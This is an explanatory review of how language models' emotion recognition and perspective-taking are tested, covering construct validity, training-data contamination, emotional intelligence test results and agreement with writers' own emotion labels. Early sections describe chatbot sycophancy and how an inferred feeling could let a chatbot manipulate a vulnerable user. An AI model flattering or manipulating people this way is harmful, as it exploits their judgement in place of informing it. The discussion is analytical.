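# Emotion Recognition and Perspective-Taking in Language Models: Whether They Can Be Validly Tested, and When Empathetic Replies Become Manipulative

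## What is being tested, and why it matters

Emotion recognition means working out from a text how its writer feels. Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to a particular person, given what that person knows, wants and feels. A chatbot needs some of both when someone writes to it about their life, and it usually answers in warm, understanding language. Researchers have tried to measure how well models do this using tests written for people, comparisons with writers' own accounts, and ratings of the replies. Researchers have also studied when a warm reply manipulates a person instead of supporting them.

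Suppose someone types "I'm fine, just tired of everything" to a chatbot. We can ask how the writer feels, how they see their situation, and what reply would help. The writer could equally be at the end of a dull week or in despair. "Everything" might mean a job or a marriage, and the chatbot has only the words on the screen to go on. Right answers to the first two questions don't settle the third, because one weary person wants sympathy and another needs somebody to ask whether they are safe.

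### Whose emotion?

Even the first question has more than one correct answer. Felt emotion is what the writer feels, expressed emotion is what the text conveys, and perceived emotion is what a reader thinks the writer feels. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) makes the same distinctions, though it calls felt emotion "experienced", and adds the emotion that the reader feels in response. The Sunday writer might feel hopeless but write something that conveys mild weariness. A friend might think the writer is irritated, and feel worried.

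People often hide what they feel, sometimes without meaning to. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) describes a model for finding Japanese social media posts whose writers were angry but whose readers did not infer the anger. The work depends on an unusual dataset in which the writer and three readers each labelled the same post for eight emotions. Readers also disagree with each other, and carelessness is only one reason. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that two people may choose different but related emotions for a passage because it carries both.

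This matters for testing because someone has to supply the labels. First-party labels come from the person who wrote or spoke the words, and third-party labels come from anyone else, human or model, who reads or hears them. Third-party labels dominate the field because, as Bagdon and colleagues explain, crowd workers can produce them at scale, while labels from authors take more time and money. But a model that agrees with third-party labels has matched perceived emotion. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) raises the question of whether researchers are modelling a reader's perception or the author's own emotion. Taking a majority vote among readers doesn't solve this problem, because it removes their disagreement but still records only what readers perceive. First-party labels have faults too, since people misremember or lack the word for what they felt, but it is hard to think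 of a better source for felt emotion.

The form of the label also affects what a test measures. Some tests ask for a word from a fixed list, such as joy or anger. Others ask for ratings of valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Despair and ordinary tiredness can both rate as unpleasant and low in arousal, so a model could do well on those two scales and still miss the difference that matters most in the Sunday message.

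### From a feeling to a point of view

The label "sad" leaves out what the person is sad about and what it means to them. Psychologists call a person's evaluation of an event an appraisal. It includes how new the event is, whether it helps or blocks the person's goals, and whether they can cope with it. In Klaus Scherer's theory, which Bagdon and colleagues adopt, these evaluations together produce the emotion, so the same event can make two people feel different things. A redundancy notice may frighten a new parent and delight a colleague who was about to resign. Emotion recognition can stop at naming the fear or delight, but perspective-taking has to identify the appraisal behind it. Perspective-taking overlaps with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them.

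Emotion recognition and perspective-taking both belong to cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks or feels without necessarily sharing it. Affective empathy means sharing or resonating with the feeling. The word "empathy" is used for both, and for much else. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes an argument by the psychologist Mark Davis and his coauthors that researchers use the same name for different things and different names for the same thing. They prefer the terms perspective taking, vicarious affect (another person's emotion setting off a similar one in the observer), and sympathy or compassion (concern for someone and a wish to relieve their suffering). The first two correspond closely to cognitive and affective empathy, and compassion is distinct from both.

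Written tests of language models concern the cognitive kind of empathy. A correct answer about why someone is upset is not evidence that the model is upset too, and the same article assumes that these systems have no feelings to share. People can rate a chatbot's reply for perceived empathy, meaning how empathetic it seems to the reader, so the rating depends on the reader as well as the reply.

A comforting reply often contains validation, which tells someone that their feeling makes sense in their situation but need not endorse their beliefs or plans. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user beyond what the facts support. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, says that people sometimes need a friend to tell them to get out of bed, or that they did something wrong and should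 apologise, which a sycophantic companion does not do.

A chatbot that correctly infers loneliness from "tired of everything" can respond to that loneliness, for instance by encouraging the writer to call a friend. The same inference could help the chatbot manipulate the writer, because it shows what they long to hear and when they are least likely to question it. Manipulation works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it.

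### How many people confide in chatbots

The Harvard Gazette piece also reports that more than a quarter of US adults, and nearly 40 percent of those under 50, turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. It credits "one study" without naming it. The source is almost certainly an Elon University poll, which Newsday covered in a story on Americans' use of AI, because the numbers and wording match.

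Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May 2026 YouGov survey of internet-using American adults. YouGov interviewed 4,268 people and matched them down to a sample of 4,031. The report counts 27% as "AI companion users", meaning that they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose was amusement or entertainment, which 66% of these users reported, compared with 38% for personal advice, 32% for discussing feelings and 20% for company when lonely.

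So the 27% figure is a poor estimate of how many people bring their feelings to a chatbot. Taking 32% of 27% gives about 9% of internet-using adults. That estimate is also uncertain, because later in the same questionnaire half of the same group agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which would raise it to nearly 14%.

A better figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which asked the question directly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, with a sample meant to represent all adults, online or not, and one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 25% use them for fun or entertainment, which explains much of the Elon total, and only 4% for companionship. The share using chatbots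 for emotional support or advice falls from 20% among people aged 18 to 29 to 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

British figures look higher, largely because the questions and the populations differ. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute (the UK government body that tests AI systems), reports that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, including companionship and social interaction. Just 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, but that is a share of regular users of language models, and it includes asking for help with decisions.

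According to OpenAI figures reported by Newsday, "self-expression", a category that ranges from casual chat to relationship advice, made up 9% of all ChatGPT messages in June 2026. Because this is a share of messages, it can't be compared with a share of people. For the United States, "about one adult in ten" is the safest summary, which is still many millions of people.

### What makes a test valid

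Psychologists cannot observe emotional understanding directly, so they infer it from behaviour, often from answers to test questions. They call an attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that the test's makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed instruments for things such as personality that they could not verify directly. A valid test must be consistent, but a consistent test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the general point that high reliability, or consistency, is necessary for high validity but not sufficient.

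The answer key is one possible weakness in a test of emotion recognition. The answer to an arithmetic question can be calculated, but for "What does the person who wrote this feel?" the test's makers have to take the answer from a theory of emotion, a panel of experts, the most common answer among earlier test-takers, or the writer. What a high score means depends on which source they use. If the key records the majority view, a model scores well by answering as most people would, and it loses marks when it reads a writer correctly and most people don't.

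Evidence can also come from outside the test. If a test measures emotional understanding, people who score well should also do well on an independent criterion, such as identifying what writers say they felt or comforting a friend in a way the friend finds helpful. Scores have criterion validity if they agree with another measure of the same thing, predictive validity if they forecast later performance, and ecological validity if they carry over to real settings. Ecological validity is a serious concern with chatbots because a test item may include every relevant fact, whereas the Sunday writer supplied only six words.

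Miners, Cote and Lievens, in *Assessing the validity of emotional intelligence measures*, argue that test developers often overlook evidence about how test-takers arrive at their answers, which they call evidence based on response processes. They ask developers to define the ability, describe the mental processes people use when exercising it, set out a theory of how differences in the ability lead to different answers, and then test that theory. To test a language model this way, a developer might change one fact that should change the feeling, such as by saying that the writer has just finished a marathon, and leave the rest of the wording alone. A model that takes the situation into account should change its answer, while one that has only learned to associate "tired of everything" with sadness may not.

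People and AI systems both take shortcuts on tests, but *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) notes that the shortcuts available to each are not necessarily the same. A test that prevents human shortcuts may therefore still leave others available to a model.

A test that is valid for humans can be invalid for a language model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may return a number even though the robot has no pulse. They identify two mismatches. First, the test's makers tuned its items on a particular human population, and the model is not part of that population. Second, the construct the test measures came from observing creatures with bodies and social lives, so it may not describe anything in a model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives an example of the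 second mismatch. A model might endorse "I worry about the future", but anxiety in humans presupposes a persistent self that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have one.

The formal version of the requirement is measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues write the score on item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ (the "loading") is how strongly the item responds to that trait, αᵢ is a baseline that does not depend on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant for a group g if F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of answers. In words, test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of each answer, whichever group they belong to. If the loadings or baselines differ between humans and models, equal scores do not mean equal ability.

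Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire as their example, and part of their argument is weaker for tests of emotional ability. Human averages on personality scales sit near the midpoint, and some items are reverse-scored, so a model that gives the same answer to every item can score like an average person. Giving the same answer throughout would not earn a high score on a test with right and wrong answers. A high score on such a test does show that the model can pick the answer scored as correct for items of that type, and Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can be informative about what models can do. But showing that the model has the ability that produces the same score in people requires separate evidence.

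That step can fail through contamination, which occurs when test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training text, so a correct answer may come from memory. In the equation above, a memorised item has a high baseline for the model because the model gives the right answer whatever its level of the trait. A person can also study a leaked exam, but a language model's training text may include the test, its scoring manual and the papers that discuss it.

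*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether models have memorised a questionnaire's items, whether they have memorised its scoring, and whether they can produce a target score. To test memory of the items, the researchers ask a model to reproduce a question from its number or fill in a missing keyword. To test memory of the scoring, they ask which trait an item measures and how many points each option earns. They then give the model a target score and see whether it can choose the answer that produces it. The four questionnaires cover personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism, so none is a test of emotional intelligence. Ruling out memory on an emotional intelligence test requires checking that test's own items and key, or seeing whether the score holds up on questions written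 after the model's training ended.

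## Emotional intelligence tests written for humans

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence in two ways. Some treat it as part of personality and ask people to describe themselves, while others treat it as an ability and set problems with right and wrong answers. Austin (2010) notes in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence* that scores from the two approaches correlate only weakly. The claim that language models now beat people at emotional intelligence comes from ability tests, which a model can take in the same written form as a person.

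In an early attempt in 2023, Elyoseph and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), in which test-takers write how the characters in short scenes would feel. The chatbot scored above the human average, but the study covered only one model and one test. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, and theirs is the result people usually have in mind when they discuss how language models do on these tests.

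### Six models and five tests

In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Copilot 365. Each model took each of five published tests ten times, in a new conversation each time. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that introduced the tests.

Two of the tests, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) and the Blends section of the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK), concern understanding emotions. The other three concern what to do about them: the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) and two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), one on regulating your own emotions at work and one on managing other people's. The table's guessing column gives the average score from picking options at random, which follows from the format of each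 test.

| Test | Task | Source of the right answers | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU, 42 items | Pick the emotion someone most likely feels, or its likely cause | Appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK Blends, 20 items | Pick the two emotion words that fit a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM, 44 items | Pick the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Expert judgement | 25% | 52% | 78% |
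| GECo Regulation, 28 items | Pick the two thoughts you would have | Research on helpful and unhelpful coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management, 20 items | Pick what you would do about someone else's emotion | Conflict-management theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |

ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, averaging 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst with 76%. On each test, even the lowest-scoring model beat the human average.

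### Where the right answers come from

In one published STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker must say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

The answer is relief. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts, who wrote the test, based its items on Ira Roseman's appraisal theory, in which each emotion has a profile of evaluations. Relief goes with the perception that something unpleasant has stopped or been averted, so it fits the case of an unpleasant supervisor who has now gone. Austin describes a similar item in which an annoying neighbour moves away, and the answer is again relief.

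A real Alfonso might instead be overjoyed, hope to get the supervisor's job, or worry about who comes next, though worry isn't an answer option. The item gives no information about his history or plans. Test-takers can answer it only because the question is what he is "most likely" to feel, which makes it a question about people in general. A high STEU score therefore shows knowledge of which emotions typically follow which situations, at least as Roseman's theory describes them. Austin similarly argues that the answers are correct within that theory but that nobody can verify them objectively.

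The researchers' blog post, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, includes another example. Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels afraid. The possible causes include a dog barking behind a fence and footsteps in a dark alley, and the correct answer is the footsteps. If Alex has a phobia of dogs, that answer would be scored as correct even though it misidentifies the cause of Alex's fear.

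Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, favour appraisal theory as a basis for tests of emotion understanding, partly because test-takers must then consider how the other person sees the event. But they acknowledge that the evaluations in Klaus Scherer's version of the theory only partly overlap with those in Roseman's, which affects how test writers construct their scenarios.

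GEMOK Blends gives the test-taker far more information. In one story, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. Her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the moment could last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness". Choosing between those requires knowing how emotion researchers distinguish near-synonyms, not just recognising that Rachel is having a wonderful time.

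No theory dictates the answers to the STEM. MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, drew the situations from interviews with 50 people and the possible responses from another 99. Two panels, of twelve and six experts, then judged the responses. The experts included emotions researchers, psychologists, therapists and life coaches. In one item, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly. A high score on items like this shows agreement with the advice that such professionals would give. Mortillaro and Schlegel point out that expert scoring is a problem when it is unclear who counts as an expert, or when the experts disagree.

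The correct answers in GECo Management come from a theory of workplace conflict. The theory names five styles (accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding) and the circumstances that suit each one, and each style is correct in four of the 20 items. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. The correct response is the one that the theory says fits those circumstances, whether or not the colleague would find it comforting.

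This general knowledge is useful to a chatbot, and a model that scored badly on all five tests would be a poor confidant. But knowing how people usually feel is different from working out how a particular person feels, and testing the second ability requires comparing the model's answers with that person's own account.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

The 56% figure depends heavily on who took the tests, and none of the samples represents adults in general. The STEM sample was 112 Australian undergraduates, and the STEU sample was 200. The GECo sample was students and university staff with an average age of 22, and the GEMOK sample was 180 online workers.

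Other human samples scored higher. In the second half of their project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests to 467 British and American adults, with an average age in the late thirties, who averaged 62%. That reduces the models' lead from 25 points to 19, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the new sample took shorter versions of the STEM and STEU. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, compared models with a group of Australian psychology students who had averaged 71% on the STEU. GPT-4o was clearly ahead of the students with 80%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. ChatGPT-4's 72% in the study by Schlegel and colleagues would also roughly match the students' average.

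The STEM gap looks especially doubtful. People averaged 52% in the original sample and 69% on the short version in the new sample. A different selection of items could explain some of this difference, and so could the scoring. Austin says the experts' judgements supplied "scoring weights" for the STEM's options, whereas Schlegel and colleagues marked each model answer right or wrong. If the 52% came from weighted scores, the human and model figures are on different scales.

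People score barely better than guessing on GECo Regulation. Test-takers choose two of four thoughts they might have in a difficult situation. Two are helpful, such as recalling a client's praise, and two are unhelpful, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. Choosing both helpful thoughts earns one point, and choosing one of each earns half a point. Random choices would average 50%, and the human average is 56%.

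Adults are probably not this ignorant about coping. Test-takers report what they would think, and many people who know that brooding is unhelpful brood anyway. Schlegel and colleagues say that the models received the original instructions, which they summarise as choosing the correct option. If the models did look for the correct option, they were answering a test of knowledge while the people were describing their habits. GECo Management has the same weakness, because test-takers choose what they would most likely do.

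Schlegel and colleagues discuss this difference between what people can do and what they usually do, but they treat it as an advantage for AI, suggesting that models can reliably perform at their best in every interaction. That goes well beyond the evidence, since all of the models' answers came from multiple-choice tests rather than conversations with someone upset.

The significance tests also overstate the evidence. They compare each human sample with 60 model scores as if each score came from a different test-taker. For the STEU, the reported degrees of freedom are 258, which is 200 people plus 60 runs minus 2. But ten runs of one model are more like one person sitting the same test ten times. On GEMOK Blends and GECo Management, DeepSeek V3 got the same score in all ten runs. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* notes that it is unclear whether to treat a model as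 an individual or as a population, and its own analysis treats each model as an individual. On that view, this study had six test-takers, and probably fewer independent ones, because the models learned from overlapping text.

Even with these caveats, the models did better than every human sample in the 2025 paper, though the margin varies a lot from test to test. The very large effect sizes, particularly the STEM difference of about four standard deviations, are much less trustworthy than the overall result.

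### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The full item lists for the STEM, STEU and GEMOK Blends are online, and researchers can freely obtain the scoring keys for the first two. Some of this material may well have been in the models' training data. Schlegel and colleagues report no direct checks for memorization like those Han and colleagues ran on personality questionnaires.

Still, reciting memorized answers doesn't explain the scores very well. The models missed about a fifth of the STEU, which has been public since 2008. After a standard correction for guessing, they earned 73% of the available marks on the STEU and 72% on the GECo Regulation items, which are under copyright. A model that relied mainly on leaked answer keys should have done better on the public test, though this is weak evidence because copyrighted text can end up in training data too.

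The first of the researchers' two arguments is that items that were easier for people also tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items. They suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. If models had only memorised the answers, there would be no reason for them to do worse on the items people find hard, so the correlation is some evidence against memorisation. But it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in item difficulty. It could also arise because some items have an obvious answer that almost any method of reading would find.

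The other argument is that ChatGPT-4 could write new tests. The researchers showed it the items it had just answered, corrected its mistakes, and asked it to write new items with their correct answers. Each of the 467 adults then took both the original and the new version of one test. Average scores were statistically equivalent, at 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions.

That average combines one new test that was far too easy with another that was much harder than the original, and the errors happened to cancel out. People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of GEMOK Blends, compared with 68%. On some of the new GEMOK items, only a few people chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct, so that answer may have been wrong. The blog post says that the new tests were as clear and realistic as the originals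 and had similar reliability and validity. In the paper itself, the researchers could establish equivalence only for difficulty.

Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average, ranging from 0.27 for GEMOK Blends to 0.74 for GECo Regulation. So the new tests measure something related to what the old ones measure, though some match the originals much more closely than others.

The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT-4 had merely reworded the originals. They had 434 people rate 3,174 pairs of old and new scenarios for similarity on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 105 new scenarios, 92 were not rated 5 or more for similarity to any original, which is good evidence against paraphrasing. One of the other 13 described a woman anxious about a flight, much like an original item about a phobia of flying.

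It doesn't settle the question about the 81%. Writing a plausible item from dozens of examples is a different task from solving an unfamiliar one, and ChatGPT-4 also supplied the answer key here. In a better test, people would write new items, establish the answers independently, and give the items to models whose training had already ended. Researchers could also alter details in the existing items, as they have done with theory of mind tests.

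### Do the tests measure the same thing in models?

Even if memory played no part, equal scores might have different causes in people and models. The tests are not especially precise even for people. Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently a test's items go together, and they usually want a value of at least 0.7. Among students at a British university, Austin found 0.67 for the STEM and only 0.48 for the STEU. In the sample of 467 adults, four of the five original tests had values between 0.41 and 0.57. This matters less for group averages than for ranking individuals. But if the items are so weakly related in people, it is hard to say what single ability a high score indicates in a model.

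These tests may partly measure verbal knowledge. MacCann found that understanding and managing emotions had a correlation of 0.73 with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge people build up through learning, which psychologists often measure with vocabulary tests. A system trained on large amounts of text would have an advantage on any test that draws on this knowledge. The evidence is mixed, however, as Austin found that the STEU correlated with vocabulary but the STEM didn't.

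Some evidence suggests that the STEU measures more than book learning in people. In Austin's study, people with higher scores were also slightly better at telling sad faces from neutral ones, but only when the face stayed on screen for longer than about a twentieth of a second (the correlations were 0.24 for intermediate times and 0.21 for the longest). We can't assume the same link holds for a language model, which may have reached the same score in a different way.

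Researchers can look for such differences by comparing each item's loading, meaning how strongly answers to it depend on the ability, between people and models. Sühr and colleagues explain that the loadings might match while the baselines differ. This weaker condition, called metric invariance, would suggest that the items relate to the ability in the same way for both groups, but that some are easier for models for other reasons, such as memory.

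Nobody seems to have published this analysis for the STEM, STEU, GEMOK or GECo. It would need many different models, because a hundred runs of one model mainly show how that model varies. The closest evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. Some of the scales still had an acceptable alpha, so an analyst who checked only for consistency would have missed the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes similar failures in later work, and *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) responds by examining which dimensions do distinguish models from one another.

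Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so these findings don't show that the emotional intelligence tests fail in the same way, but they do show that someone needs to check whether they do.

### Asking a model whether it shares people's feelings

The five tests concern cognitive empathy. Williams and Rosman also tried to measure affective empathy, the sharing of another person's feelings, by giving eleven models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. People who take it rate how often statements about their emotional reactions apply to them. The researchers told the models to respond as if evaluating their own emotional experiences.

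Psychology undergraduates average about 45 points, but GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, and five models, including Copilot, scored zero. Williams and Rosman conclude that models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy, and suggest that this combination lets models give objective, consistent support without emotional fatigue.

The scores of zero are suspicious. Half of the statements in this questionnaire describe a lack of empathy and are scored in reverse, so someone who answered "never" to everything would get half marks. To score zero, a model would have to answer "never" to every empathetic statement and "always" to every callous one. It is more likely that the models declined to answer, or said they had no feelings, and that the researchers recorded this as zero. The article doesn't say how the researchers handled refusals.

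Models often refuse to answer questionnaires written for humans. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) identifies these refusals as a general problem with reusing human scales, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites refusal rates near 30% across major models. It also cites score shifts of 5 to 20% when researchers translate an item into another language.

Even if every model had answered every question, the low scores would be no better evidence that models lack affective empathy than high scores would be that they have it. The scores show how these models described themselves in 2024. A person's report about their own feelings is useful, despite its faults, because the person has the feelings and some access to them, though Williams and Rosman acknowledge doubts about whether such questionnaires measure affective empathy even in people. Developers can train a chatbot to say that it has no emotions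 or to say "I feel for you", and either kind of training would change the score without changing anything the questionnaire is meant to detect.

### Benchmarks built for models

Researchers have also begun to write emotional intelligence tests for language models. EQ-Bench and EmoBench are established examples, and *AttuneBench* (2026) is a newer one that uses conversations. These tests avoid the problem of decades-old items, but people still have to decide which answers are right.

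Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 items in Chinese and English for *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the benchmark, called FACET, has correct answers and tests how well models recognise and predict emotions, judge what is socially appropriate and grade how serious a crisis is. The other part ranks the models by comparing their replies in emotional conversations, two at a time.

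On the questions with correct answers, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. The 81% from 2025 came from different items and scoring, so these lower scores don't mean that newer models are worse. All nine models, including the American ones, did better in Chinese than in English. One possible reason is that the answer key reflects Chinese expectations about how people express feelings, and the English versions lose some of the cues.

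Models ranked very differently on the two halves of the benchmark. GPT-5 came near the top on the questions, but its replies ranked eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. Kimi-k2 scored only 47% on the English questions, but its English replies ranked first. According to Lv and colleagues, models such as GPT-5 often recognised the emotion and then moved straight to a structured list of solutions. These results are a strong reason not to use a multiple-choice score to predict how well a chatbot will comfort someone.

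Concealed emotions were the hardest to recognise, and no model got more than 38% of these items right in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without offering any suggestions, and the junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt aggrieved. The keyed answer is aversion or dissatisfaction, and Lv and colleagues conclude that models mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt. That may be true, but a real person in that meeting could easily feel both, and could judge better than the experts which was stronger.

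## Comparisons with what the writer says they felt

The researchers invented the scene in that test item, so nobody can ask the junior colleague how they felt. We could ask the writer of a real text, but most emotion datasets don't include the writer's answer.

GoEmotions, which Dorottya Demszky and colleagues published in 2020, is the standard example. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* describes it as a set of Reddit posts that third-party annotators labelled using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". A model trained on labels like these learns to predict the emotions annotators perceive, and a general-purpose chatbot tested on them is scored on the same task.

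Disagreement among readers might at least warn us that a text is hard to interpret, but researchers usually discard it. Emily Ohman and Anna Koufakou observe in the *Proceedings of Computational Affective Science (CAS) @ LREC 2026* that most language-processing systems still assume a single "gold" label, typically chosen by majority vote, and treat variation between annotators as noise.

### How to measure agreement

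Studies that ask writers what they felt need a way to score how well a reader's or model's labels match the writers' answers. The share of matching labels can be misleading when an emotion is rare. Suppose that writers mark 20 of 100 posts as sad, a reader also marks 20, and they agree on 10 of them. They also agree that 70 posts are not sad, so 80% of their labels match. But a reader who marked no posts as sad would also match the writers on 80%.

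Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both sides kept their own rates of labelling but chose posts at random. In the example, they would agree by chance on "sad" for 4% of posts and on "not sad" for 64%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

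F1 leaves out the 70 posts that neither side marked as sad. It combines precision, the share of the reader's "sad" labels that match the writer's, with recall, the share of the writer's "sad" labels that the reader found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall are both 10 out of 20 in the example, so F1 is 0.5. Picking 20 posts at random would give an F1 of about 0.2. When there are many emotions, researchers often average the F1 scores of all of them. This average, called macro F1, gives a rare emotion such as grief as much weight as a common one such as joy.

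Ratings on a scale need a different measure. Pearson's correlation, r, shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but it ignores constant errors. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) penalises them:

CCC = 2rσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, and the μ terms are the averages of those sets. If five writers rate their moods as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates the same moods as 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.5.

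### Social media posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Jiayi Li and colleagues asked Americans to upload screenshots of their own social media posts from the past year, and collected 729 posts from 123 authors. Each author reread their posts and chose, from the GoEmotions list, all the emotions they believed each post expressed. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same screenshots.

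The models matched the writers' own reports of their emotions better than either group of readers did, but still not very well. The models' macro F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the demographically similar readers and 0.28 for the others. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

The models' lead came entirely from recall. Their average precision was 0.38, the same as the similar readers', but their recall was 0.50 compared with 0.29. The models tended to assign more labels than the writers did, and they called only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the writers. A longer list of emotions is more likely to include the right one, but it is less useful to a chatbot, which has to choose which feeling to respond to.

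For sadness, grief and curiosity, the similar readers did as well as the models or better. Relief was among the hardest emotions for both readers and models. Models can correctly identify relief in the test item about Alfonso's departing supervisor because the item states what unpleasant thing has stopped. People writing real posts often leave that out.

Confusion between similar categories, such as joy and excitement, does not seem to fully explain the low scores. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad groups, macro F1 rose only to 0.54 for the models, 0.47 for similar readers and 0.45 for the others. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

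Readers and models did best when the author used words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a post that read "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other failures were on Reddit comments that the readers saw without the surrounding discussion.

The question asked writers to label what they thought their posts expressed, which limits what these results show about felt emotion. Someone who wrote a cheerful post on a terrible day could correctly label it as joy. Readers' labels may therefore differ from what the writers felt by more than these scores suggest. More than half of the posts also contained images, so this wasn't purely a test of reading text.

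The human readers were crowd workers who spent about a minute on each post, and the researchers combined the votes of three people in each group but of five models. A friend of the person who wrote the post, taking more time, might well have done better than both the crowd workers and the models.

### Ratings made in the moment

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether models trained on observers' ratings could predict speakers' ratings of themselves. They trained one audio model and two text models on podcast segments that observers had rated for valence and arousal. They also tried two general-purpose language models without further training.

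One test used MuSE, a collection of 273 spoken monologues averaging two minutes. Speakers rated their own valence and arousal straight after each one. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) between the models' predictions and these ratings was close to zero for arousal (0.005 to 0.13) and mostly between 0.26 and 0.34 for valence. An audio model trained on podcasts reached 0.48 when predicting observers' ratings of arousal in MuSE, but only 0.03 when predicting the speakers' own.

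Human observers did no better, so we shouldn't attribute this to a weakness peculiar to models. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue and compared them with the speakers' ratings, the CCC was −0.18 for arousal and 0.35 for valence. The best models came about as close to the speakers' valence ratings as the observers did.

The paper's main finding that arousal is unpredictable depends on MuSE. In the other test, which used acted conversations from the IEMOCAP collection, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.53 for arousal and no higher than 0.42 for valence. The speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings. Human observers' ratings were much closer to the speakers' own than in MuSE, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence.

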